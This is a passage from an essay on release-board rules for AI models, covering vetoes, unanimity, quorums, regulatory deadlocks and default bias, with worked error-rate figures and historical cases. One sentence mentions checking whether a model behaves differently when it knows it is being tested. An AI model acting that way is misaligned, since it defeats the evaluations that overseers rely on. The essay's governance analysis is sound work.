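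*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't support a general rule of conformity. That is a fair objection to applying the rule to every new idea, but it has less force for published model weights. People remember the lone innovators who turned out to be right, and a society can tolerate many lone failures only if it survives or reverses each of them. Bostrom and colleagues mention Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Australians could not undo the introduction, just as a developer can't recall published weights.

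The curse also applies to vetoes. When any one member can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides for everyone, and the group does too little. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The same effect explains why a release board that requires unanimity holds back 41% of safe systems.

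### How unanimity can backfire

The table is based on each member voting on their own judgement. Under a unanimity rule, a thoughtful member may have a reason not to vote that way, and the rule may then prevent fewer wrong releases than the table suggests.

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) explains how requiring a unanimous vote to convict can lead jurors to vote guilty despite their doubts. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote guilty. A juror with doubts may reason that, in that case, eleven other people have seen evidence of guilt, which outweighs one person's doubt, and so vote guilty too. If the others reason the same way, their votes carry less information than each juror assumes.

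In this model, as a jury grows, the chance of convicting an innocent person approaches zero under a majority rule or a fixed supermajority, but not under unanimity. Unanimity can even lead to both more convictions of innocent people and more acquittals of guilty ones.

The same happens on the five-member board. A member with a doubt can change the result only if the other four approve. If those four voted honestly, four members think the system is safe and one doubts it, which is good enough for release, so the doubting member should approve. But if every doubting member did this, the board would approve everything. In the stable outcome, members with doubts approve anyway about a quarter of the time, and the board releases 1.1% of unsafe systems and holds 32% of safe ones. Requiring only four approvals is better on both measures, releasing 0.7% of unsafe systems and holding 8.1% of safe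 ones.

Members have no such reason to hide their doubts under the four-approval rule. A doubting member's vote decides the outcome only when exactly one colleague has objected. Two doubts among five members are too many to justify release, so the member should object. A threshold that matches the stakes therefore also encourages honest votes.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Groups of three or six students had to guess which of two jars they faced. Each student privately saw one ball, which matched the jar's colour with probability 0.7. Groups decided either by majority or under a rule that required unanimity for one of the two answers, the equivalent of a conviction. Some groups held a straw poll before the vote.

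The experiment confirmed that people vote strategically. Under unanimity, about a third to a half of the students whose ball pointed to innocence voted to convict anyway. The theory predicted that this share would rise from 31% in groups of three to 65% in groups of six. The share rose with group size, but by less than predicted.

Contrary to the prediction about group mistakes, unanimous groups wrongly convicted less often than majority groups did. Larger unanimous groups also did so less often than smaller ones, although the theory predicted an increase with size. One reason is that real people vote somewhat unpredictably. A stray vote to acquit seldom changes the outcome under majority rule, but it always prevents a conviction under unanimity.

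The experiment suggests that members may suppress private doubts when they know everyone must agree, so it is a mistake to assume that five members who approved a release had no doubts. A company can't conclude from the experiment that unanimity is safe or that it is useless, because the students were playing for small sums and knew exactly how reliable their evidence was, which release boards don't.

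Discussion should help, since a member who can explain a doubt doesn't have to choose between hiding it and blocking the release. In the experiment, most students honestly reported which ball they had drawn in the straw poll. But how much discussion helps probably depends on the voting rule and on how far members trust each other's motives. Chen (2002) reports in *Judging the Jury Vote* Feddersen's view that unanimity encourages discussion less than some people have supposed. A board could ask each member for a written judgement before the meeting, circulate all five, and only then discuss and vote. This would keep the members' judgements independent until everybody has formed a view.

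### Who should hold a veto

The calculations so far treat the members as interchangeable, but real overseers know different things. Suppose a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and only the board's biologist is equipped to notice. The biologist objects with probability 0.9. Each of the other four objects with probability 0.1, no more often than they would to a safe system. If it takes two objections to hold a release, the model is released 69% of the time, because usually none of the other four object.

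If the biologist's objection alone can also hold the release, the figure falls to 9%. However, wrong holds rise from 8.1% to 14.7% of safe systems, assuming the biologist is wrong about safe systems as often as everybody else. Giving all five members a veto would raise them to 41%. A veto that specialists can use only within their own subject therefore offers protection with far fewer wrong holds than unanimity, as long as the company has worked out which subjects need one.

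The company must also decide what counts as valid grounds for a veto. Other people can check an objection such as "The model gives usable help with a step that our threshold rules out." They can't check "I'm not comfortable," but an experienced reviewer's discomfort may be the first sign of a real problem. A sensible rule might let a vague objection delay a release briefly and require specific evidence for a longer hold. It could also require the objector to describe the test or change that would end the hold, so the developer knows what to do next.

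Wang warns of "authority without consequence", in which the person who decides doesn't bear the results. Wang is writing about AI providers that control how their customers use a model, but a board member who blocks releases and never has to explain the delay is in a similar position. The opposite problem is at least as likely inside a company. A head of security with a large bonus tied to the launch date can't freely use a veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues want decisions to be challenged by someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on those decisions going through.

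### Launch polls and stop cords

Before a rocket launch, the flight director asks each controller in turn for a "go" or "no-go", and one no-go holds the launch. Each controller answers only for one system, such as guidance or propulsion, and checks it against limits that engineers wrote down beforehand. Each specialist can therefore veto the launch, but only on defined grounds.

A single veto also suits the stakes of a crewed launch, because a wrong launch can kill the crew, while a hold often lasts only hours or days. A single veto may suit an AI release less well, because its dangers have fewer agreed limits and a hold can last months.

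A poll works only if objections reach the people who make the final decision. On the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. Their managers withdrew the advice after NASA officials challenged it. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Every organisation that had to approve the launch had done so, but the presidential commission that investigated found that the officials who made the final decision hadn't known about the engineers' original advice. An AI release rule could guard against this by sending the original objections to the board, including any that a manager has since withdrawn.

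Toyota's factories give a similar power to far more people. Any worker who sees a fault can pull an overhead cord, known as an andon cord, and Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that nobody may punish the worker for pulling it. The first pull calls a team leader, and the line keeps moving until the cars reach the end of their stations. If the leader has solved the problem by then, a second pull cancels the stop, so a groundless doubt disrupts very little. If the leader hasn't arrived or can't fix the problem, the line stops by default.

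Under American rules for offshore oil and gas installations, anyone on board may stop work that poses an imminent danger, but only the person with ultimate authority over the work may restart it, and that decision must be recorded in writing. An AI company could apply the same terms to an evaluation or a preview, letting any engineer on the test team pause it but only a named person restart it.

Both examples come from settings where the danger is physical and usually visible to anyone nearby, but a tester who sees an AI model behave oddly may not know for weeks whether it matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the mechanisms of this kind that they collected as illustrations, not as evidence that they would work for AI.

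### Vetoes that delay and vetoes that end the matter

A veto can block a proposal permanently or only delay it. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year, after which the Commons can pass them without the Lords' consent. A release rule can similarly let a single member delay a release but allow only a larger group to refuse it.

Whether one member should be able to block a release depends on how long the hold lasts. On the earlier figures, with a 60-day hold, letting any one member block a release is better than requiring two objections only if a wrong release does more than about 151,000 units of harm. That threshold falls to about 2,500 if the hold lasts one day, and rises to about 917,000 if the objection keeps a safe model out of use for a full year. If a wrong release does the original 10,000 units of harm, a single objection should hold the release only if the board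 can settle the matter within about four days.

A board could therefore let any one member hold a release for up to four days and require a second objection to extend the hold. This assumes that the board can resolve the objection in that time. Four days may be enough to rerun a test or read a log that the summary left out, but not to find out whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. For questions like that, the first objector should use the time to persuade a colleague to object too. The rule should also limit each member to one such hold per submission unless there is new evidence. Otherwise, a single member could delay a release indefinitely by repeating short holds.

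Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for outside supervisors, with a fast right of appeal and a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. They also propose recording and publishing each override, along with the reason and the name of the person responsible.

Publishing weights is the strongest case for a veto without a time limit, because a hold that expires on schedule would lead to a release that nobody can reverse. Even then the veto needn't be final, since the developer can change the model, gather better evidence and ask again.

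The rule for overriding a veto matters as much as the veto itself, because it often sets the real threshold. Suppose any member of a five-person board can hold a release, but the other four can override the hold if they all agree. If nobody changes their mind, this has the same error rates as requiring two objections to block a release. If three of the other four are enough to override, a release needs only a simple majority. This may still be better than an ordinary vote, since the others have to hear the objector's reasons before they override. But if the chief executive can override a hold alone, the board's error rates no longer matter much, because the board is effectively advisory.

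*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) says that one of the main choices in setting up a board is whether its decisions bind the company. In 2022, a majority of the advisory board at Axon, which makes Tasers, advised against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. The company announced plans for such drones anyway, and nine members resigned. Axon then paused the project, so the advisers did have some influence, but only by resigning, which they could do only once.

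### The objection that vetoes invite bargaining

Someone who can block a release can ask for something in return for approving it. A head of research might approve a model in exchange for more computing time, and a government overseer might hold up a release until the developer drops a lawsuit. The threat of a veto can be enough to get the concession, so there may be no vetoes on record.

The Polish parliament shows the danger of giving every member a veto. From the middle of the seventeenth century, any deputy could end a session and void everything it had passed. Nobles and foreign governments learned to pay deputies to use this power. During Augustus III's thirty-year reign, only one session passed any laws. The permanent members of the Security Council also use their vetoes for reasons that have little to do with a resolution's merits. Bostrom and colleagues mention that the Soviet Union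 repeatedly blocked other countries from joining the United Nations.

The Polish veto was about as bad as a veto can be, though. A deputy could object for any reason, one objection destroyed the whole session's work, and no other body could override it. A four-day hold on safety grounds, which lapses unless a second member supports it, gives its holder much less to sell. A developer facing a launch date might still pay to avoid the delay, but the member couldn't extend it alone.

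Written reasons offer limited protection against pretextual vetoes, because a competent reviewer can always find a real gap in a safety file and object to that. A pretext is easier to spot afterwards, from what ended the hold. If a member drops an objection after the developer adds a safeguard or runs another test, the veto served its purpose, even if the two sides bargained over the details. If the member drops it on the day a budget is approved and the model hasn't changed, the other members should ask why. A company that publishes how many decisions changed after a challenge, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, could also record what had changed.

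## Quorums, ties and absent reviewers

The error rates in the last section are for a board on which all five members vote. Suppose instead that each member has a 30% chance of missing a decision, independently of the others. Each member who votes still objects to 80% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, and a decision still takes three votes. The board then needs a rule for how to count a missing vote.

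If silence counts as approval, a member stands in the way of an unsafe system only by both taking part and objecting, which has probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The system gets out if at most two members do so:

0.44⁵ + 5 × 0.56 × 0.44⁴ + 10 × 0.56² × 0.44³ = 0.0165 + 0.1049 + 0.2671

That comes to 38.9% of unsafe systems. A member objects to a safe system with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Three or more members do so only 0.3% of the time, so the board rarely holds back a safe system.

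If silence counts as an objection, a system is released only if at least three members take part and approve it. For an unsafe system, each member does so with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the chance of release is 2.2%. For a safe system, the probability per member is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the board holds 26.7% of safe systems.

The board could also count only the votes cast, usually with a quorum. The chance that exactly k of the five members take part is C(5, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁵⁻ᵏ, which gives 0.2% for nobody, 2.8% for one member, 13.2% for two and 30.9% for three. The board would therefore miss a quorum of three 16% of the time and a quorum of four 47% of the time.

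The table compares these rules using the same loss figures as before. Where the board counts only votes cast, a tie holds the release.

| Rule | Unsafe systems released | Safe systems held | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 5.8% | 0.9% | 12.1 |
| Silence counts as approval | 38.9% | 0.3% | 77.9 |
| Silence counts as objection | 2.2% | 26.7% | 20.1 |
| Votes cast, no quorum | 6.3% | 5.9% | 16.0 |
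| Votes cast, quorum of three, otherwise hold | 5.2% | 19.2% | 21.6 |
| Votes cast, quorum of three, otherwise release | 21.5% | 2.9% | 44.6 |
| Votes cast, quorum of four, otherwise hold | 2.0% | 49.2% | 32.8 |
| Votes cast, quorum of four, otherwise release | 49.1% | 2.0% | 99.5 |

A quorum protects a decision only if the rule also specifies what happens when the quorum isn't met. If the release goes ahead anyway, raising the quorum from three to four more than doubles the share of unsafe systems that get out, because nearly half of all systems are then released without a vote. If the rule doesn't specify the outcome, a manager will have to decide, probably with a launch date approaching.

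Having no quorum beats every quorum in the table. Two members are almost as good as five here because the model assumes that everyone is equally competent and that absences are random. Quorums exist for cases where those assumptions fail. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) describes their aim as stopping a minority from making decisions that the majority would reject. The lone Delaware director who voted himself 25 million shares is the extreme case. On a release board, the missing member may also be the only biologist. A quorum of "three members, including the biologist" guards against that better than a quorum of four.

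Much of the loss in the hold rows also comes from assuming that a failed quorum holds a model for the full 60 days. If the board with a quorum of three instead meets again every week until enough members come, the average loss falls from 21.6 to about 15.7. Meeting again helps when members are ill or on holiday, but not when a seat is empty or a member stays away deliberately.

### Staying away on purpose

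In the opening case, a quorum of three approved the release by 2 votes to 1. If the objector had stayed silent like the other two members, there would have been no quorum and, under hold by default, the model would not have been released. The rule therefore gives a reviewer who opposes a release a reason not to vote when their vote would complete the quorum.

Release by default gives reviewers who want a model released a reason to stay away. Suppose a panel needs all three of its members for a quorum, and two want to hold the model while the third wants to release it. The third would lose the vote by attending, but can get the model released by staying away until the deadline passes.

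Referendums can create the same incentive at a much larger scale. Some countries disregard the result unless enough of the electorate votes, so an opponent who expects to lose can do more to defeat the proposal by abstaining than by voting no. *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout* (2008) covers every referendum from 1970 to 2007 in the countries then in the European Union, and estimates that a turnout quorum raises abstention by more than ten percentage points. The exact figure is uncertain because countries that adopt quorums may differ in other ways that affect turnout, but the theory also predicts that abstention will rise.

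Failure to reach a quorum isn't good evidence that people didn't care. Herrera and Mattozzi show in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* that a quorum requirement can keep turnout below a level it would have exceeded without the requirement. In Weimar Germany, referendums in 1926 and 1929 both won more than 90% of the votes cast but failed because the yes votes came to less than half of the electorate. Opponents in 1926 had urged people to stay at home, so anyone seen at a polling station more or less revealed how they were voting.

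One possible fix is to require a minimum number of yes votes instead of a minimum turnout. This doesn't reliably help in referendums. *Approval vs. Participation Quorums* (Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko, 2023) finds that supporters of the status quo may abstain strategically under either kind of rule. The fix works better on a small board, provided the required number is a majority of all the seats. If a release needs three approvals out of five regardless of attendance, staying away has the same effect as voting no, so a member gains nothing by being absent.

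Board members know each other's views far better than voters know other voters' views, so they can more easily work out when an absence would help them, and their colleagues can more easily spot a strategic absence. Bednar and Phillips mention rumours during the first Trump administration that the only Democrat on the Federal Communications Commission would resign to stop it repealing its net-neutrality rules. In August 2025, more than 50 Democratic legislators left Texas to deny the state's House its two-thirds quorum for a vote on a new congressional map. They came back after two weeks, and the majority passed the map. A walkout delays a vote, which achieves little unless a deadline or default will deliver the result the absentees want.

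### Ties at the energy regulator

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity prices in the United States. When a company files a rate change, the change takes effect after 60 days unless the commission acts. FERC has five seats and a quorum of three. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Provides Guidance on Reviewability of Constructive Approvals* points out that four commissioners can meet the quorum and still split 2 to 2.

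In 2014, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) tied over payments to power plants that New England's grid operator had set by auction. Connecticut and the advocacy group Public Citizen had argued that the prices reflected market power. The tie let the rates take effect on day 61 "by operation of law", in the words of a notice from FERC's secretary. The challengers appealed, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2016 that the deadlock had produced no order to review, and customers paid the rates. According to Steptoe's *DC Circuit Court Ties Its Hands in Case of FERC Deadlock*, the judges regretted the result. By Public Citizen's account, they thought the legal reasoning of the commissioners who had favoured the rates was "questionable at best".

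Gibson Dunn (2018), a law firm, wrote that rates had seldom taken effect without a written order, but that repeated long vacancies had made ties and lost quorums a real possibility. In October 2018 Congress added section 205(g) to the Federal Power Act. Rates still take effect if the commissioners split 2 to 2 or lack a quorum, but the law now treats their inaction as an order accepting the filing, which opponents can challenge. Each commissioner must also add a written statement of their views to the record.

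The first appeal to test the new section concerned PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States. Its auction rules had taken effect in 2021 after another tie. Judge Roth, writing for the appeals court in Philadelphia, called this "action by inaction", and the court upheld the rules. Ohio's utility regulators then asked the Supreme Court to step in. E&E News' *Ohio utility regulators urge Supreme Court to rein in FERC* reports that they objected to how far the judges had deferred to the commission. They had a point, since courts defer to an agency's expert judgement, and half of FERC's commissioners had reached the opposite judgement. There is also the question of how FERC's lawyers should defend such a decision. Danly, in *Statement of Commissioner James P. Danly*, argued that they shouldn't tell a court that the commission held a position it had considered and not adopted.

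A tie can also affect later votes. The D.C. Circuit (2023) reviewed a new electricity market in the American Southeast that took effect after the commission split 2 to 2 on whether the whole proposal was lawful. A majority of the commission later approved the tariff changes needed to run the market. A preview released because of a tie could similarly affect an AI board's later votes, since the board would then be deciding about a product that already had customers.

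At the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, a tie has the opposite effect. In June 2023 its six members split 3 to 3 on whether to start writing rules for AI-generated deepfakes in political advertisements, so the commission took no action (Roll Call, *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads*, 2023). A tie favors one side at both agencies, because a group asking the FEC for a rule needs a majority and a company proposing a change at FERC doesn't.

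### The labour board's 600 void decisions

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which settles disputes between employers and unions, also has five seats and a quorum of three. In December 2007 it had four members, two of whose appointments were about to expire. By law the board could delegate its powers to a group of three, of whom two were a quorum. Fisher Phillips' *Supreme Court Rules That Two-Member NLRB Did Not Have Authority to Act* describes how the board delegated all its powers to such a group just before the appointments expired. The group's two remaining members, a Democrat and a Republican, then carried on alone until March 2010 and decided almost 600 cases.

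In *New Process Steel v. NLRB*, the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 in June 2010 that two members of the National Labor Relations Board had no authority to decide cases without a third member in office (SCOTUSblog, *New Process Steel v. National Labor Relations Board*). The majority read the law as requiring the group deciding cases to keep three members, so two could act if the third was absent, but not if the third seat was vacant. The ruling invalidated 27 months of decisions, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Process Steel* (2010).

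Neither of the two members could decide a case without the other, so they hadn't seized power for one party. Their workaround was sensible and public, and several lower courts had agreed with them, but it still failed. The labour board could at least hear the cases again, whereas a company couldn't start over once it had published a model's weights. Before a reduced board approves anything, the company should therefore find out whether that board has the power to act.

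### Agencies with empty seats

Bednar and Phillips list 15 American commissions that went without a quorum for at least a month between January and early October 2025. The Federal Communications Commission probably doesn't belong on the list, because the Senate confirmed a third member within weeks. The others include the labour board, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. In most cases the immediate cause was President Trump's removal of members. Resignations and expired terms explain most of the rest.

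The FEC has had the longest-running quorum problem of the large agencies. It needs four votes to do anything important, and it has had fewer than four members since 1 May 2025. Broussard (2026), the commission's chair, explains in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* that staff still examine campaign reports, accept complaints and write recommendations, but nobody can act on the recommendations. Raw Story's *'We are hobbled'* (2026), citing figures from CBS News, reports that the backlog of enforcement cases doubled in a year from 154 to 307, and that the commission hasn't resolved one since losing its quorum. It had closed 180 in the twelve months before that loss. The FEC's lawyers told a federal court in *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026) that the commission couldn't authorise an investigation, or even its own defence in a certain kind of lawsuit.

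Garrett (2025), writing for the Congressional Research Service, notes that campaign finance law remains in force when the Federal Election Commission lacks a quorum, and that the commission may enforce it once the quorum is restored. But most cases expire after five years. When an earlier period without a quorum ended in 2020, the commission had nearly 500 delayed cases, and some expired without a ruling, according to NOTUS's *Trump Has Kneecapped the FEC and Won't Fix It*. The time limit therefore lets some offenders off, even though the law has no clause excusing them when the commission lacks a quorum.

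The commission may soon gain two members. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that a Senate committee sent two nominees to the full chamber on 1 December, when nearly a third of the waiting cases were close to the limit. They would bring the commission to exactly four members, the number of votes it needs, so each member would have a veto until another seat was filled. Vacancies would have turned a two-thirds rule into a unanimity rule without anyone amending it. An AI board that needs a fixed number of approvals would face the same problem.

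Other agencies have kept making decisions with even fewer members. In February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Litigators Urged to Challenge Potentially Inquorate Agencies* (2026), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had one of its five members, the Federal Trade Commission two of five and the National Credit Union Administration one of three. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission can do this because its own rules set the quorum at three, or at however many members are in office if there are fewer. Bednar and Phillips compared 76 commissions and found that almost half have no quorum or voting rule in the laws that created them. Commissions that write their own rules tend to choose ones that let them keep operating. That's understandable, but a quorum that shrinks with the membership stops being a safeguard when few members are left, which is when it would matter most.

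Whoever appoints a board's members can trigger the default for a missing quorum by leaving seats empty. Bednar and Phillips describe how Trump, in his first term, declined to appoint members to a chemical safety board that he wanted to abolish. A chief executive who appoints a release board could do the same. If releases go ahead without a quorum, the chief executive can easily weaken the board by leaving two seats empty. If releases are held until there is a quorum, the chief executive has a strong reason to fill the seats quickly. This argument for holding releases doesn't depend on how dangerous the models are, but it fails if the person filling the seats wants releases held, as a hostile government might.

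### How the trade court stopped working

World trade disputes have been handled under both defaults. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed trade from 1948, a panel of experts heard a dispute and wrote a report, which bound nobody until the member countries adopted it by consensus. The losing country was a member, so it could block the ruling against itself. Losers sometimes did this, but many accepted defeat because they expected to win other disputes later.

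When the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced this arrangement in 1995, its members reversed the default. A panel's report now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, and no winner has ever agreed. In exchange for giving up their veto, countries got a right of appeal to a new Appellate Body of seven people, three of whom would hear each case.

The reversal didn't apply to appointments, which still needed consensus. The United States complained that the Appellate Body was exceeding its powers, treating its past rulings as binding and missing its 90-day deadline, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. As terms expired, the number of members fell from three to one on 10 December 2019, and the last member left a year later.

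Under the World Trade Organization's 1995 rules, members can't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. The appeals body has no members, so a country that loses can appeal and keep the ruling from taking effect until the body is filled. This gives losing countries back the veto they had before 1995. Lawyers call it appealing "into the void". Indonesia did it in 2022, after losing a case to the European Union over its ban on exporting nickel ore, and the United States did it in 2023, after losing several over its steel and aluminium tariffs. Since 2020 the European Union, China and a number of other members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, but the agreement binds only those who join.

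The clause on adopting reports was about as firm as such a clause can be, and it remains in force. It failed because an earlier step required a quorum, and any one country could block the appointments needed to reach it. A company whose rule sends overdue releases to an appeals committee could have the same problem if the committee has no members or only the chief executive can appoint them.

### Alternates, delegation and tie-breakers

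Alternates are the most direct remedy for absence. If two alternates can take any empty seat on the example board, and are away 30% of the time, the chance of missing a quorum of three falls from 16% to 2.9%. If each member has a personal alternate, the chance falls to 0.6%, and the board's average loss drops to about what it would be with everyone present. These figures assume that the alternates were named in advance by the company, are as capable as the members, and have read the file. American law allows acting officials to run most departments during a vacancy but generally not to sit on commissions, which is why the FEC couldn't bring in two temporary commissioners for a year.

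Delegating authority to staff suits long vacancies better. In February 2017, just before FERC lost its quorum for six months, it authorized its staff to suspend rate filings and to let them take effect subject to refund. Without this delegation, filings would have taken effect automatically and permanently. Staff could keep a matter open, but FERC left final decisions to a later commission. An AI board could likewise let its staff extend a hold or restrict a preview, but not publish weights.

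The timing of a delegation also matters, because the Supreme Court indicated in *New Process Steel* that powers an agency delegated to its staff before losing its quorum might survive the loss. The main danger is that a broad delegation makes the board unnecessary. The Consumer Product Safety Commission relied on delegated authority to continue after a resignation in 2025 left it with a single commissioner (National Law Review), which raises the question of whether it needs the other four seats. Bednar and Phillips also worry that agencies bury delegations in staff manuals, where outsiders can't tell who is deciding.

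A tie-breaker guarantees a result, but the tie itself is evidence that the system may be unsafe. If four members of the example board vote, they split 2 to 2 on 4.9% of safe systems and 15.4% of unsafe ones, so a tie triples the odds that the system is unsafe, from about 1 in 50 to about 1 in 16. Giving the chair a second vote adds no information. Bringing in a fresh reviewer adds one opinion. If that reviewer approves, the board has in effect voted 3 to 2, which by the earlier calculation is enough when the loss from a wrong release is 4,000 units but not when it is 10,000. A tie-breaker therefore makes sense for a small preview, but for published weights the board should hold the release after a tie. Whoever proposed the release shouldn't have the deciding vote either. The European Commission in effect has that power when its committees deadlock on its proposals.

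Counting only votes cast lets a board keep working through ordinary absences, and in the table it does better than treating silence as an objection. But if the board also requires a quorum, members who would lose a vote can get their way by walking out and breaking it. A board that trusts its members might accept that risk. A board with a known split would do better to require a fixed number of approvals, and either accept that more releases will be wrongly held or use alternates to reduce that number.

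Requiring members to record an abstention, with a reason, takes very little effort and helps with every other remedy. The reason shows, for example, whether to find a substitute for a member with a conflict of interest or to get test results to a member who is waiting for them. The statements that FERC's commissioners must now file after a tie also give a court something to examine. However, reasons can be evasive, and nobody can make an absent member write one.

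The board can prevent members from blocking a decision through silence by counting abstainers towards the quorum. Until 1890, members of the US House of Representatives could prevent a quorum by sitting in the chamber and refusing to answer to their names. Speaker Thomas Reed ended the practice by having the clerk record them as present, and the Supreme Court accepted the method two years later. A release board could count any member who has opened the file as present.

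## Why reviewers leave the default in place and how to test whether they review

A release board can count a member as present for opening the file, but that member may approve the release without reading past the first page. People tend to leave an existing or preset option in place more often than its merits explain, which psychologists call status quo bias. Anyone choosing a default needs to know how strong this tendency is and which option it favours.

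### Experiments on the status quo and on doing nothing

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a questionnaire about hypothetical decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students chose from a neutral list of investments. Others read that much of the money was already in one of the investments and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Of the 66 options in the main questions, 46 were most popular as the status quo, less popular on a neutral list and least popular when another option was the status quo.

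If a share n of people would choose an option from a neutral list, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that the share choosing it becomes

- 0.17 + 0.83n when it is the status quo
- 0.83n when another option is

If people like two options equally, the status quo wins by about 59% to 41%. An option that only 39% would pick from a neutral list would still narrowly win if it were the status quo. The bias was weaker when people had a strong preference, so a default probably matters most in close cases.

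An inherited number can have a similar effect. Students playing a water commissioner had to divide scarce water between a town and farmers. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when the previous commissioner had given it 300,000. A release board that inherits the last model's risk threshold might likewise set the new one close to it, even if the new model is quite different.

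The students were unpaid and their choices were hypothetical. But *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the decisions with more than 600 Americans online and found clear bias in all but one, the choice of a car's colour. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger in real decisions, where people have habits and past choices to defend. They also found it in employees' real choices of health plans and pension investments.

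Omission bias, a related tendency, is judging harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent those deaths but might kill some children itself. To minimize deaths, a parent should accept any vaccine that kills fewer than 10 in 10,000. Many people wouldn't, and those who were reluctant accepted only about 5 on average. Connolly and Reb (2003) argued that much of this reluctance came from how researchers had asked the question.

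Doing nothing usually keeps things as they are, so a bias toward inaction is hard to separate from a bias toward the status quo. Ritov and Baron tried to separate them in *Status-quo and Omission Biases* (1992), using cases in which something would change unless a person acted. People still tended to prefer inaction. This matters for release by default, where a new model goes out if the overseer does nothing. If Ritov and Baron are right, a reluctant overseer may allow the release, even though it is a bigger change than blocking it, because objecting feels like the act others could blame them for.

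### Pensions, organ donation and publication bias

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Of the employees hired after the change, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it, even though the earlier group had had longer to join. Well over half of the automatically enrolled participants kept both the preset contribution and the preset fund, a combination almost nobody had chosen before.

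In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when the form assumed they weren't donors, 82% when it assumed they were, and 79% when there was no preset answer. The gap was larger between European countries, where at least 86% of people counted as consenting if the country presumed consent, but no more than 28% if it required people to sign up. Yet Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised actual donations by only about 16%. Families and hospitals also affect whether a donation happens. Changing a default for reviewers can likewise change the number of recorded approvals much more than the quality of their decisions.

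*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 default studies covering more than 73,000 people. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise an option's share from 50% to 75%. Results varied widely, and some defaults had no effect or backfired.

That average may be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies of nudges (techniques for steering choices, including defaults) and found an average effect of 0.43. They acknowledged some publication bias. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a stronger correction and got 0.04, so the true average could easily be zero. For the kind of nudge that includes defaults, their evidence was inconclusive.

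This is a good reason to distrust the pooled figure, but the pension result still stands. Madrian and Shea used one employer's complete records, and the change was far too large to be explained by selective publication of small experiments. Defaults can have large effects on people who haven't formed a firm view. The size of the effect on a release board is much less certain.

### Experts and committees

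Experience doesn't remove a default's influence, but overseers should depend on defaults less than new employees choosing a pension do. Many new employees know little about pensions and don't want to spend an evening learning, whereas overseers are supposed to know the subject, and reading the file is their job.

Patel and colleagues (2016) studied a change to the prescribing software at the University of Pennsylvania's health system that preset the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box. The generic share rose from 75% to 98%. Many of those doctors may not have cared which version the patient got, so this is weak evidence about hard medical judgements. Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) gave family doctors a harder decision about a patient with hip pain who was already due to see a surgeon. The share who sent the patient to the surgeon without starting a new drug was 53% when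 one untried drug was available and 72% when there were two, apparently because choosing between the drugs was difficult. A board with several possible safeguards to choose from might similarly leave the existing plan alone.

Voting can magnify a small individual bias. Suppose each of five members would vote for a release half the time on a neutral ballot. If launching is the status quo and each member's chance of approving rises to 59%, a majority approves 67% of the time. If holding is the status quo and the chance falls to 41%, a majority approves 33% of the time. This assumes that members vote independently and are as biased as the students.

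Discussion could weaken or strengthen the default effect. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, found that whether groups are more biased than individuals depends on the bias and on how the group combines its members' views. There seems to be little direct evidence on expert committees that face a default and a deadline, which is the case a release rule has to cover.

### Two possible status quos

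Either holding the model or launching it could be seen as the status quo in a release decision. Nobody outside the company can use the model yet, so leaving things as they are could mean holding it. But if the company has announced a date and briefed its customers, carrying on as planned means launching. Even when a rule requires approval, everyone in the room may believe the launch will happen unless somebody stops it.

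Something like this happened on the night before the *Challenger* launch, when Morton Thiokol's managers withdrew their engineers' advice against flying in the cold. The engineers had set the limit at 53 degrees Fahrenheit because cold stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. NASA required its contractors to certify that they were ready to fly, so the default was formally to hold. *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned*, from The Public's Radio, reports that the launch had already slipped five times and that NASA officials objected that the engineers couldn't prove the O-rings would fail. One engineer later said, "It's impossible to prove that it's unsafe."

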